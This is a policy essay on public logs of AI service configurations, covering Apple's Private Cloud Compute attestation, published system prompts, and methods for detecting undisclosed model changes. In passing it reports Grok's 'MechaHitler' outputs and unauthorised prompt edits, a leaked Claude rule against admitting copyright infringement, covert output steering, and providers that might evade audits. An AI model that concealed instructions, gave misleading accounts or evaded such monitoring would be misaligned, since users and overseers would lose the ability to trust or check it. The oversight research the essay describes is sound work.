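Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) servers handle its AI features when a task, such as summarising a long email, is too demanding for the device. Apple announced PCC in 2024, mainly to persuade users that not even Apple could read or keep what they sent. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that ordinary cloud services offer no widely used way for a phone or browser to confirm that a server is running the software its operator claims, or to detect when that software changes. Apple designed PCC to let its devices make these checks.

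1. Apple records measurements (hashes) of all the code in a new version of the server software in a public append-only log. It publishes the software itself within 90 days, or sooner if the relevant updates become available.
2. When a server starts, its hardware lets it run only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server. The server can then produce a signed attestation of that code.
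3. The phone builds a request that contains the prompt, the name of the model it wants and settings for how the model should answer.
4. Apple's load balancer, which has no information about whose phone is asking, offers a small group of servers that are probably free.
5. The phone checks each server's certificate and compares its attested measurements with the log.
6. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can open it. It sends the request through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
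7. A server decrypts the request, answers it and deletes the data.

The fifth step does the same job as Chrome's SCT check, but the user has no warning page to click through, because a server that fails the check never receives a key that would decrypt the request. Unmitigated Risk's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have*, a blog post about certificate authorities, uses PCC as its worked example of a system in which the user's device, rather than Apple, decides whether a server is acceptable.

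Outside researchers have confirmed that Apple's devices follow this procedure. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on a Mac and then confirmed their findings on an iPhone. They watched the messages that background programs exchanged while the Notes app summarised a text. One of these programs, privatecloudcomputed, checked the server's attestation and sent the request. The researchers also found that the device decides when to use the cloud without telling the user, and has no setting that keeps every task on the device. Most users don't know that their phone has contacted a server, so only an automatic check would protect them.

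Apple also offers rewards for finding faults, which makes it more likely that someone reads the logs. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, anyone with a suitable Mac can list the logged releases, check that the log is consistent, download the software and run it in a simulated server. Apple offers up to $100,000 to anyone who can run unattested code on PCC, and up to $1 million for the most serious attacks on users' requests. Few providers of chat services would fund that much scrutiny of their own logs, so an app store that required logging would need to consider who would read them.

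### What Apple's log covers

Apple designed the log to support a privacy promise. For that purpose, the log needs to record the code that handles people's data, because a change to that code could cause a server to keep data it should delete. A change that makes the model ruder, more cautious or more favorable to one insurance company does not threaten that promise. The table compares Apple's published commitments with what a full configuration log would contain.

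| Part of the configuration | What Apple has committed to |
|---|---|
| Operating system and other server software | Logs measurements of all code and publishes the software |
| Model weights | Protects the files against tampering, but promises log entries only for code |
| Choice of model and adapter (a small add-on that tunes a model for one task) | No log entry, since the device names both in its request |
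| Prompt | No log entry, since it travels in the encrypted request |
| Settings that can change while a server is running | No specific promise, though the programs that read them are in the log |
| Google-hosted machines, added in 2026 | Keeps a separate append-only ledger of the hardware |

Apple's research tools let outsiders run the server software with "demonstration models", which doesn't tell them what the production model is. Dittmar and colleagues ran tests from December 2025 to early March 2026, and Apple announced a new model in January. To find out whether the production model had changed during the tests, they had to repeat selected questions and compare the answers. They concluded that it had stayed the same. A hash of the weights in the log would have let them check this with one lookup. The requests they examined did name a model, "instruct_server_v1.base", but as with DeepSeek's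 "deepseek-chat", the name may not always refer to the same model.

Another of their experiments shows why a log of code may not reveal how a server behaves. Each device holds a long-lived credential that shows it may use PCC. The researchers overwrote one part of this credential at a time with zeros and sent requests. The servers rejected credentials with a blank challenge or a blank key identifier but accepted one with a blank signature. Apple's published source code includes a check of that signature, so someone who had read only the code would have expected the servers to reject it. Dittmar and colleagues concluded that the check seems not to be switched on. The fault is minor, because an attacker would still need a second valid token, and it does not expose anyone's data.

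A setting might explain the discrepancy, though the researchers did not establish this. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' published documents, captured a revised contents page of Apple's security guide for PCC. The page lists "runtime-configurable properties and cloud-distributed assets" that manage a server's behaviour between restarts, and an appendix on the programs that read them. If Apple changed such a property but no code, the code measurements would stay the same. Outsiders would see the change only if Apple logged the property separately.

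Suppose that Lark's provider adopted Apple's design without altering it. If the provider stored the system prompt inside the server software, the travel-insurance sentence would change the measurement, and phones would refuse the server until the new measurement was in the log. Readers would know on 17 March that something had changed, although they might wait until June to inspect it. If the provider instead kept the prompt in a setting, or had the app send it with each request, the log would show nothing. A device maker that wanted to copy PCC for this purpose would therefore have to specify where a provider may keep its prompts, filters and weights. (How much of a full configuration attestation can vouch for is a separate technical question.)

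### Google's models under Apple's rule

In 2026 Apple began using another company's AI technology in PCC, which could have made it the first device maker to impose a logging rule on an outside provider. Shrivastava reports in *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech* that Apple and Google announced a collaboration in January under which Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. In June Apple said it would run some of its most demanding AI tasks on NVIDIA graphics processors in Google's data centres.

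Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* promises that the same rules will apply on Google's servers. Apple will publish all the software, and its devices will trust only software that Apple has approved. For any component that could leak user data if an attacker compromised it, the attestation must rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement that Apple would add the full set of protections gradually during testing.

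Google has publicly accepted these terms. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), two senior engineers at Google Cloud, wrote that the companies had built a platform that meets Apple's "rigorous security, confidentiality, and transparency goals". So a leading AI developer has agreed to run servers that users' devices will refuse unless the servers' software appears in another company's log.

But Google is Apple's supplier. Apple is the provider because it controls the software and offers the service under its own name. Apple calls the models Apple Foundation Models, while NVIDIA describes them as "custom-built by Apple and Google". Either way, Apple's promise covers code, so Apple has not committed to recording the change if Google supplies revised weights. Apple's announcement also does not extend the rule to Google's own Gemini app, which iPhone users can open without any such check.

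The arrangement better supports the case for buyers. Google wanted Apple's business and built to its specification, much as a vendor might for the GSA, except that Apple's devices can enforce the specification on every request. The arrangement also shows that the design can work outside Apple's hardware. *OpenPcc* (2026), a proposal for an open version of PCC, argues that Apple's proprietary software and hardware make its system practically impossible to use on ordinary servers. The move to NVIDIA and Intel chips weakens the hardware part of that objection, but the software still belongs to Apple, so another provider would have to write its own or adopt an open design.

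A case closer to the browser's would arise if an app used Apple's software to pass a request to an outside provider's model. In *Private Cloud Compute trust model across multiple cloud vendors*, a June 2026 post on Apple's forum, a developer asked whether this kind of routing carries the same privacy guarantees as Private Cloud Compute or whether those cover only Apple's own cloud models. Apple could respond by refusing to pass requests to any provider that did not log its configuration. Its operating system would then do the checking and turn away a third party at the moment of use. Apple's June announcement sets no such condition.

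### Apple on both sides of the check

The main objection to PCC as a model is that Apple makes the device, runs the servers and vouches for the hardware. The security firm Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) warned that attestation would give users only limited guarantees because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". *OpenPcc* makes the same objection, that the operator and the root of trust (the component every other check relies on) are "essentially the same party". On this view Unmitigated Risk is too generous to Apple. The device decides which servers to accept, but it does so with a program that Apple wrote and can replace with an update.

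The criticism is fair of Apple's own service, where Apple, like a chat provider, writes both the app and the server software. It matters much less if Apple is checking another company's service. Apple would have no obvious motive to hide an edit to Lark's prompt, and Lark's provider could not rewrite the iPhone's operating system to remove the check. CT worked because it had the same separation between the checker and the company being checked.

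Apple's move to Google's data centres has already spread trust slightly beyond Apple. flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a hostile blog post, complains that the new servers rely on components from NVIDIA, Intel and Google instead of Apple's own security chip. For anyone worried about Apple vouching for its own systems, that is partly an improvement, since a false attestation for a sensitive component would now require more than one vendor to fail or collude.

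The post's other complaint is that Apple's builds are not reproducible, so an outsider cannot compile the published source code and get exactly the program that Apple runs. Dittmar and colleagues make the same point, and add that Apple releases only part of the source. This is a serious limitation for privacy, because experts have to work backwards from the compiled program to find out what it does. It matters less for a configuration log, because an outsider can still compare the compiled program with the measurement in the log to tell when Apple has changed it.

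A more worrying problem for a configuration log would be a server that passes attestation even though the measurement leaves something out. The blog flyingpenguin reports that Trail of Bits found this in a comparable system at WhatsApp, Meta's messaging service, and rated eight findings as highly severe. The post is a critic's summary of that audit, and it treats WhatsApp's and Apple's systems as the same, although different companies built them. Still, the failure it describes would completely defeat a logging rule. If a provider could load a different prompt or filter without changing the measurement, the phone would accept the server and every proof would be valid.

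### What an app store can see

App review is a weaker check than the one the phone itself performs. A store examines an app before publishing it and again when the developer submits an update. This works reasonably well for a program whose behaviour depends on the code inside it, but less well for a chat app, which contains little more than a window for messages. The model, the prompt and the filters are on the provider's servers.

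Suppose that a store approves a new version of Lark's app on 10 March. A reviewer asks it a few questions, perhaps one about travel, and gets sensible answers. A week later the provider edits the system prompt. The app has not changed, so the provider has nothing to submit and the store has nothing to review. Even a reviewer who reopened the app would see only one user's conversation, and could not tell whether a new recommendation came from an edit or from ordinary variation in the model's answers.

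A store could still require providers to keep logs. The simplest rule would be to require each AI app's submission to identify its log, which the store could automatically check every day for new entries and missing checkpoints. This would cost little and would catch a provider that had stopped logging altogether. It would not catch a provider that logged one prompt and ran another, and a month without new entries might mean either that nothing had changed or that the provider had stopped recording changes.

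A stricter rule would require the app to include a standard component that asks the server for an attestation and an inclusion proof, and refuses to send the user's message without them. The provider could not simply remove the component in an update, because app review would easily spot that it was missing. It would be harder for reviewers to detect an app that included the component but bypassed it.

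The operating system could do the job more reliably if it could tell which connections to check. Every secure connection uses a certificate, so an iPhone can enforce CT without knowing what a server is for, but nothing marks a connection as leading to an AI model. Developers would have to declare which of their servers answer AI requests, and a declared server might only forward messages to the machine that runs the model. Apple avoids this forwarding problem in PCC because the phone encrypts each request directly to the attested server, and the machines in between can't read it. Other providers would have to rebuild their systems to work the same way.

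Providers would not have to adopt all of PCC's privacy rules. According to Dittmar and colleagues, the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude store conversations and use them to improve their models, whereas Apple deletes requests after answering them. A log does not require deletion, so an attested server could keep every conversation as long as the software that kept them was in the log. But each provider would have to run its models on hardware that can attest to them and change its app to encrypt to those machines, which is far more work than a CA had to do to embed SCTs.

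### Penalties short of removal

An app store's best-known sanction is to remove an app, but Apple and Google would be reluctant to remove one that many customers use every day. Device makers have milder options, because they control what an app may do on the phone as well as whether people can install it.

Apple controls some of these abilities through entitlements, permissions that it grants to particular apps and that the operating system enforces. In the software that Dittmar and colleagues studied, only Apple's own programs had the entitlement to send requests to PCC. To send requests from their own program, the researchers had to switch off two of the Mac's central security protections, which they advise doing only on dedicated research machines. An ordinary developer could not have put such an app on the market.

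Apple could grant an entitlement only to AI services that log their configurations. For example, a logged service could answer requests passed on by Siri, while an unlogged one would stay in the store as an ordinary app. If Apple applied the rule only to new integrations, users would lose nothing they already had. The penalty would resemble Chrome's first one, which removed the company name from the address bar. It might work better on AI providers because they would lose access to users rather than a green label.

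This mechanism would also let Apple raise the requirement in stages. Apple could first ask for hashes of the weights and the system prompt, then ask for attestation once enough providers had suitable servers. The treatment of retired certificate logs is a precedent for changing the rules without penalizing those who complied with the old ones. Google could do something similar with Android, although a phone's manufacturer may also have a say in which assistant the phone features.

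### Routes around the phone

An app-store rule would not cover people who use the same service in a web browser, where they can already do most of what a chat app offers. The provider could send users to its website if its app disappeared from the store. Android users can also install apps from outside Google's store. Browser makers could ask websites for the same proof, but they would have to identify AI services across the whole web, where nobody reviews a site before it opens.

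People also reach AI services through other companies' apps. If an airline's app includes an assistant built on Lark, the phone connects to the airline, and the airline's server sends the question to Lark's API. A store could make the airline declare which provider it uses and check whether that provider logs. But the airline has its own prompt and would have to log that too. A rule aimed at a few dozen chat services would then apply to a very large number of developers, many of whom added a chatbot with little effort. Under CT, the CAs did this work for website owners. The nearest equivalent for AI would be for providers to log their business customers' prompts, which those customers might resist.

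A logging rule tied to Apple's own AI features would also have no effect where Apple does not offer them. The developer on Apple's forum asked what apps should do in the European Union and China, where the new features were not fully available at launch. An app store rule would reach further, but to enforce it Apple would have to use the sanction it is most reluctant to use.

Apple and Google would also be judging their competitors. Google offers Gemini on phones that run its operating system, and Apple's AI features compete with the chat apps in its store. A rival could ask why it should log its prompts and filters when Apple has promised only to log code. Apple could address that complaint by adding hashes of its model weights, server settings and standing instructions to the log it already runs before asking others to do the same.

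## The case for voluntary adoption by providers

A provider could start a configuration log without waiting for a legislature, a customer or Apple to demand one. It knows when it changes its prompt, filters and model, so it can record those changes more easily and completely than an outsider could reconstruct them. Two companies already publish some of this information. Anthropic has published the system prompts of its Claude chat apps since August 2024, and xAI has published Grok's since May 2025. Their conduct since then is the best available guide to how voluntary logging would work.

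### What a provider would gain

Recording changes to a prompt takes very little work. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes a tool that checks Anthropic's published prompts once a day, compares each with the previous version and has an OpenAI model summarise the differences. Claude Fable 5.1 wrote all the automation code. If one outsider can run this as a sideline, the company that writes the prompts can easily hash each one and send it to a log. Proving that the servers run the logged prompt would be harder. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, suggests that developers announce plans to use hardware attestation for this, but warns that it might reduce performance.

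Publishing its configuration also lets a company show critics how it has responded to a problem. In July 2025 Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and searched for Elon Musk's views when users asked for its own. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that the name came from a web search Grok ran when someone asked for its surname. xAI changed the prompt and posted the new text on the code-sharing site GitHub, where critics could read it instead of relying on a press statement. One added line told Grok to base its answers on its own analysis.

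A public record could also clear a provider of suspicion. That same month, an anonymous user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, then available only on a $300-a-month plan, would not reveal its system prompt. Willison relayed the report in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, then added that a display fault might be the cause, and later that nobody outside xAI could tell what the cause was. If xAI had published Heavy's prompt, anyone could have checked it for an instruction to keep the prompt secret.

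Chan expects commercial rewards too. Hospitals and governments might favour developers that can show their models follow published rules, and rivals might then compete to offer better evidence. He thinks Anthropic probably prompted other developers to publish safety frameworks when it released its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will manage severe risks as its models improve. California's legislature later cited such voluntary frameworks when it made them compulsory for large developers. A provider that logged its configuration early could hope to influence a later law in the same way, including which changes must be logged and how soon. Chan does not propose a configuration log. His argument concerns reports on a model's behaviour, and this part of the case extends it to records of the model's settings.

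### Who publishes prompts

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, tracks in its AI Safety Index whether companies publish the prompts of their chat services. In July 2025 it found that two of the seven companies it assessed did so. It found two of eight that November and two of nine in the latest edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence gathered up to 3 June. The two were Anthropic and xAI every time.

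| | July 2025 | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chat prompts for 6 models | 9 models | 13 models |
| xAI | Prompts on GitHub, with a promise of regular updates | Prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3 and three other uses | Same list, last updated in December 2025 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | None | None | None |

Anthropic first shared a prompt in March 2024, with the release of Claude 3. That August it began publishing prompts regularly and promised to record changes to them. The promise covers the web and mobile apps but not the API, nor Claude Code and Claude Cowork, which carry out longer tasks for users.

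xAI began publishing after two unauthorised changes to Grok's prompt. In February 2025 an edit briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as spreaders of disinformation, and xAI blamed an unnamed employee. The South Africa edit followed in May. xAI then put Grok's prompts on GitHub and promised to keep them up to date. It did something similar in July 2026, after users of its coding tool discovered that the tool could upload whole folders from their computers. According to Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, xAI disabled the feature and released the tool's entire source code. This kind of openness is welcome, but it starts only after something has gone wrong, and so leaves no public record of the period in which it went wrong.

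Some of the companies that publish no prompts have a partial excuse, because anyone who runs a downloaded model can choose its prompt. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had released the weights of leading models by July 2025. Mistral makes a related complaint about the index in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), saying that businesses decide how to tune and deploy its models. The excuse doesn't cover services that the developers run themselves, and the index lists no published prompts for those either.

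The index also misses some disclosure outside chat services. Willison notes that Mistral released the source code of its coding assistant, Vibe, with the main prompts in separate files that are easy to find. Anthropic keeps its own coding assistant's code closed. Voluntary logging would probably be just as uneven, with each company logging the products that are least awkward to log.

By June 2026 Anthropic had been publishing its chat prompts for 22 months, and neither OpenAI nor Google had followed, so competition had done little to spread the practice. The index's grades suggest one reason. Its reviewers gave xAI a D for information sharing and OpenAI a B-, although xAI had published its prompts and OpenAI had not. The category has ten indicators and the reviewers could weight them as they liked, so publishing prompts earned xAI little credit even from people who care about transparency.

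Publishing prompts also invites questions that a secretive company avoids. When Fable 5.1's prompt included a long new passage against reproducing song lyrics, Willison doubted that it was a coincidence, since Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell had sued Anthropic over lyrics days earlier. According to the automated summary on his site, Anthropic had also dropped rules meant to keep users from growing too dependent on Claude, such as one against inviting them to continue a conversation. Users benefit from knowing about such changes, though the company may face a day of awkward commentary.

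### Whether published prompts matched those in use

In May 2025 someone leaked what appeared to be the full system prompt of Claude 4. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) compared it with the version Anthropic had published. The leaked copy began with the published text, so what Anthropic had disclosed was accurate, but the leaked copy then continued for thousands of words. Anthropic had left out the instructions for Claude's tools, including 6,471 tokens (words or parts of words) about web search. The unpublished part included a rule that Claude should never admit to copyright infringement, even if a user accused it.

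A year later, Anthropic was still leaving out the tool instructions. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) asked Claude to list its tools and got 23 names with descriptions, none of which Anthropic had published. But he called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat services, so by April 2026 he apparently no longer counted xAI.

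A third comparison, in September 2026, concerned the rules for ending an abusive conversation. Fable 5's published prompt told Claude to give one warning and then allowed it to end the chat. Fable 5.1's published prompt doesn't mention this, but when Willison asked the model, it described a detailed procedure and separate blocks of instructions that Anthropic adds to the core prompt, depending on which features the user has switched on. Language models can be wrong about their own instructions, so its answer would be weak evidence on its own.

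According to *System prompts*, the index page for its archive, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, "used in some chats with web search turned off". Other chats, including all those with web search on, use versions that it doesn't publish. The archive is therefore a genuine sample of what Claude receives, but a reader cannot use it to find out which instructions applied in a particular conversation.

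xAI's record is worse. When it explained why Grok had posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, it blamed a prompt that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. Willison looked for that wording in the prompt history xAI had published and could not find it. He put the gap down to xAI updating the repository by hand, and suggested that it should update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Chan points out that the risk framework xAI issued the following month still described no safeguards against unauthorised changes to the prompt.

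All of these comparisons come from one blogger, who relied on a leak, companies' own statements and models' responses to him. Most readers of a published prompt have nothing to compare it with.

### A record that its owner can change

Like a log, Anthropic's archive keeps old prompts beside new ones and gives their dates. But Anthropic can edit any page without leaving a trace that outsiders can rely on. An apparently older copy of Anthropic's *System prompts* lacks the newer copy's sentence about unpublished versions. The newer wording is franker, but neither copy shows when Anthropic changed it or whether the unpublished versions already existed while the old wording was up.

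The counts also differ slightly. The index records three published prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 by June 2026. In September, after Anthropic had moved its prompts to separate pages for each model, Willison described two on the Haiku page, dated October 2025 and January 2026. The Future of Life Institute may have miscounted, or Willison may have mentioned only some of them. With a Merkle tree, anyone could find out by counting the entries and checking that the current tree contains the earlier one.

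GitHub gives xAI's readers somewhat more protection. Git, the version-control system it uses, links each change to the one before it by hash, so anyone with an old copy can tell if the owner rewrites the history. But Git lets users choose the date on a change. Willison openly back-dated each change in his timeline to match Anthropic's pages, and a provider could use the same method to make a late disclosure look timely.

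Suppose Lark's provider publishes its prompts on an ordinary web page. On 17 March it adds the travel-insurance sentence to Lark's prompt but does not update the page. In May, after a user complains, it adds the new prompt to the page and dates it 17 March. Later readers would believe that the provider disclosed the change on the day it was made. If the provider used an append-only log, the entry would come after those from April, and anyone who had saved an April checkpoint could show that the entry was not in the log then.

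A company can also stop updating the prompts it publishes. xAI's repository had not changed for about six months when the institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. The repository listed Grok 4 and Grok 3 but not Grok 4.1, the model the institute was assessing. xAI might not have changed its prompts in that time, or it might have stopped publishing the changes. A voluntary log could remove this doubt if the provider promised an entry every day, including days when it had changed nothing. Readers could then notice a missing entry within 24 hours.

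A voluntary log would not fix omission, the most common fault in the published prompts, because providers would choose what to record. Anthropic could log the hash of its core prompt every day and still leave out the blocks it adds for search or memory. A provider that logged only its core prompt might even start moving sensitive instructions elsewhere. Anthropic took its rules on abusive conversations out of public view when it moved them, though nobody has shown that it did so to avoid disclosure.

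### How far optional disclosure spreads

Few publishers signed their work on Hugging Face or the Python Package Index, where signing was optional, but every package on Maven Central is signed because the site rejects unsigned ones. These sites serve different groups of programmers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of requiring signatures. Certificate logging is a better test because the browser and the certificate authorities were the same before and after each deadline for logging. Logging rose most sharply around the deadlines, and even Cloudflare volunteered only after Google had announced that logging would become compulsory.

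The available evidence for AI is less clear. No regulator, buyer or platform yet requires a public configuration log, so the figures show only what companies do without such a requirement. The table uses the institute's 2026 evidence on nine companies.

| Disclosure | Uptake |
|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework, promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 | 5 of the 7 companies that signed |
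| Answering the G7's public questionnaire on safety practices, launched in February 2025 | 3 of the 6 companies based in G7 countries |
| Publishing a detailed specification of how models should behave | 2 of 9 |
| Publishing the prompts of a chat service | 2 of 9, one of them out of date |

Governments organised the first two, which spread furthest. This complicates Chan's account of how safety frameworks became a norm. Anthropic's example may well have mattered, but companies at Seoul also publicly promised to publish frameworks, though two, Mistral and Z.ai, had still not done so two years later. Nobody has asked companies as a group to publish their prompts. An agreement to log at a similar summit might do better than Anthropic's example has done alone.

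The other two rows describe documents that outsiders could use to catch a company contradicting itself, by comparing the text with what the model does. Even so, OpenAI publishes one of them in detail. Between May 2024 and December 2025, it released six dated versions of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI clearly can keep a public version history, but it keeps its live prompts secret.

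According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025 among the six companies scored every year, while Anthropic and AI21 rose from the bottom half to the top two. Google, OpenAI, xAI and three other companies scored zero for basic information about their models, such as what kinds of input a model accepts. A company's rank can fall just because others disclose more, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) concludes that the industry is withholding key information.

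Companies disclose even less about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf by browsing the web or running programs. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers publish agent-specific safety documents for only four of 30 agents and give no data from outside testing for 23. An agent's tools and prompts affect what it can do as much as its model does, so a configuration log would be most useful for agents.

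In one encouraging sign from the 2026 record, five of the nine companies answered the institute's own survey. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that there had been little or no interest at first. He has an obvious reason to think his survey matters, but companies that once ignored it now consider its questions worth answering.

### Promises that companies can revise

By mid-2026 several companies had made commitments that they could extend to include logging. Meta's latest safety framework commits it to publish a specification of how its models should behave in different contexts, including when they act as agents, and then to publish the results of tests against that specification. Anthropic's framework includes commitments to outside audits. Auditors with access to deployment records could compare them with a public log, as Illinois's auditors could if the state's law required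 such a log. Neither company has promised to log its configuration settings, and both would have to widen commitments that are mostly about severe risks.

The obstacle to voluntary adoption is that companies revise their commitments. The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause development unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds, in some cases by making the pledge depend on what competitors did. Anthropic did so in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. One reviewer called the pattern a "moving goalpost". Axios cautions that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that view, but their criticism concerns changes to the companies' own published documents.

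A company that abandoned a promise to pause might well keep a promise to log its configurations, because a pause could cost a leading developer billions of dollars and a log entry costs almost nothing. How companies treat other inexpensive promises is a better guide. xAI's promise to update its repository cost little to keep, yet the company had not posted an update for about six months. For two years, Anthropic has kept its promise to publish changes, within limits it sets itself.

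Companies also seem more comfortable disclosing other people's misconduct than their own decisions. OpenAI published nine reports between February 2024 and February 2026 on people who had misused its models, but told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, said its members had successfully shared information about threats and vulnerabilities. It did not say which firms had shared information or what kinds of incident the information covered.

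Chan's argument about coordination is the best reply to these worries. A developer may refuse to take on the burden of a new practice alone but accept it if it knows that its rivals are doing the same. Large developers have taken a similar view of pauses. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind's chief executive all expressed support for slowing or pausing development, provided that companies in several countries did so together on terms that everyone could verify. Logging would be much easier to coordinate. The companies could agree on a format and a start date, and each could check daily whether the others had posted an entry. But if one stopped, the rest could do little except complain or stop too.

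A company could make its promise to keep a log harder to break by writing it into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish. Breaking the promise could then bring a penalty under existing law. Like New York's power to add publication duties, this approach would suit weapons filters better than chat prompts. The company could also weaken or drop the promise in the next version of the framework, much as four large developers have done with their pledges to pause.

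## Can an enforcer check a log entry without seeing the provider's secrets?

When a browser opens a secure connection, the website sends its certificate, so the browser has the document whose logging it must confirm. An AI provider sends only answers and keeps the configuration, parts of which it may regard as trade secrets, on its servers. Chrome checks a proof on every connection, whereas most of the candidate enforcers of configuration logs would check a provider's documents once or annually.

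An enforcer could try to establish that an entry exists, that the provider's entries are complete and true, or that the running service matches the latest entry. Chrome uses SCTs to establish that an entry exists. Its check also covers the match, because a server has to show a certificate to use it. Chrome leaves the question of whether entries are true to domain owners, who know which certificates they requested. An AI service offers no similar shortcut, so an enforcer would need separate evidence for each of the three.

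### Existence, truth and match

Any program can confirm that an entry exists from its inclusion proof and the log's checkpoints, without seeing any of the provider's secrets. The main problem is with searches. As transparency.dev points out, a log cannot prove that it has returned every matching entry. If Lark shared a log with hundreds of other services, an agency that searched for Lark's entries could get the one from 3 March but not the one from 17 March, and not notice. To be sure of seeing every entry, the agency would have to download the whole log or insist that each service have its own.

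Whether anyone can confirm that an entry is true depends on what it describes. The Go programming language has a public log of hashes for its software modules, and anyone can check that no version of a module has two different hashes. In Sigstore, only the person named in an entry knows whether they made the signature. Entries about Lark's prompt are like Sigstore's, since only the provider, and anyone it gives access, can tell whether the hash belongs to the real prompt.

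Checking that a log is complete is even harder. A single deployment record can prove an entry false, but proving that nothing is missing takes all of the records and a full list of the settings that could have changed. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (Camargo, 2026) describes several ways to steer a model while it runs, including adjusting the probabilities of particular words just before the model picks one. Lark's provider could use this to make its partner's name come up more often when people ask about travel insurance. A log that recorded only the weights, prompt and filter would be accurate but miss the change, because all three would stay the same. Camargo calls this commercial use "Probability Placement" and illustrates it with invented figures, so the paper is a warning about what a logging rule should cover, not evidence that a company has done this.

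Camargo also proves that answers alone cannot show which part of a service causes its behaviour. If a provider steers a model towards some words and away from others, a different model with no steering could have exactly the same probabilities of choosing each word. To tell the two systems apart, someone who sees the answers would also need something like access to the server, attestation or a reference copy of the model.

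### How far each enforcer could get

Every candidate enforcer could automatically confirm that entries exist, at almost no cost. The table shows what else each could check with its current powers and technology, assuming providers kept logs. Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what it would cost a regulator or a buyer to audit an entry.

| Enforcer | Are the entries complete and true? | Does the running service match? | Main cost |
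|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Partly. The EU's AI Office can demand documents about duties under the AI Act, and Illinois's audits start in 2028 | No routine way to tell | Expert staff and auditors' fees |
| Government buyers | Only if the contract opens the provider's records | Repeated tests can show a shift but not its cause | Officers' time and a testing programme |
| Private buyers | Rarely, because large providers seldom negotiate | The same | Each buyer pays for its own tests |
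| Clouds that run the model themselves | Yes for the weights and their own software, no for customers' prompts | The same | Hashing each delivery, which takes minutes |
| Model aggregators | No | Partly, for open models | Running a reference copy |
| App stores | No | No | A daily automated check |
| Device makers | No | Yes for server code, as Apple shows with its own service | Providers must move to hardware that can attest |

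If a provider logs voluntarily, outsiders can confirm little more than that its entries exist, unless the provider invites an auditor in. Regulators' auditors are the most likely to see a provider's records, but they would rarely look at them. An annual audit could still uncover an edit that lasted a week, provided nobody had falsified the deployment records, but by then people would have bought the insurance.

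Some techniques could narrow these gaps. Before sending any data, a customer's software could use attestation to confirm that the server had loaded the logged files. Signed responses would give the customer a record linking each answer to a log entry. Statistical tests of the live model would show if its behaviour changed on a day with no log entry.

In principle, attestation can work without revealing secrets. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design for a public agency that scores grant applications with a model. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a list of hashes for the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software, and records the list in a transparency log. A verifier independent of the agency then compares the server's attestation with the list. Because the verifier handles only hashes, it doesn't need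 to read the prompt or obtain the model, but it also can't judge whether the prompt is fair.

A commercial chat service would be harder to cover, because its prompt may not be among the files a server loads at startup. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes an attested service that refuses to load a model unless the weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and the configuration match their expected hashes. If the provider's app added a prompt to each request, as Apple's devices do, a check at startup would not detect changes to that prompt.

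*IMMACULATE* (2026) offers something close to a signed response. The provider publishes a hash of its full-precision model and attaches to each answer a commitment to the numbers the model used to choose its words. If the user asks for an audit, the provider must be able to justify that commitment. The provider stores about 1 KB per token, even for the largest open models, and can delete the data after a deadline if nobody asks for an audit.

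Statistical testing is the cheapest option and needs the least cooperation. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) estimates that hourly checks of one service would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two existing methods. The study monitored 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months. Six of those providers accounted for 36 likely changes, a little over one per service per year. But the method needs the model's word probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable services on OpenRouter returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that doesn't need them and tests it on 131 services from 34 providers.

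These methods detect change of any kind, and Chauvin and colleagues don't try to distinguish new weights from an edited prompt or different graphics processors. They measured sensitivity on models they had fine-tuned, pruned or altered with random noise, so their results don't show how often the method would notice one added sentence in a prompt. Checking a service against a named configuration requires more than detecting a change. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a service with a reference copy of the declared model, using questions that look like ordinary traffic so that a dishonest provider can't pick them out and answer them with the right model. An aggregator can run a reference copy of an open model, but for a closed model the tester would need access to the weights, which are the provider's most valuable secret.

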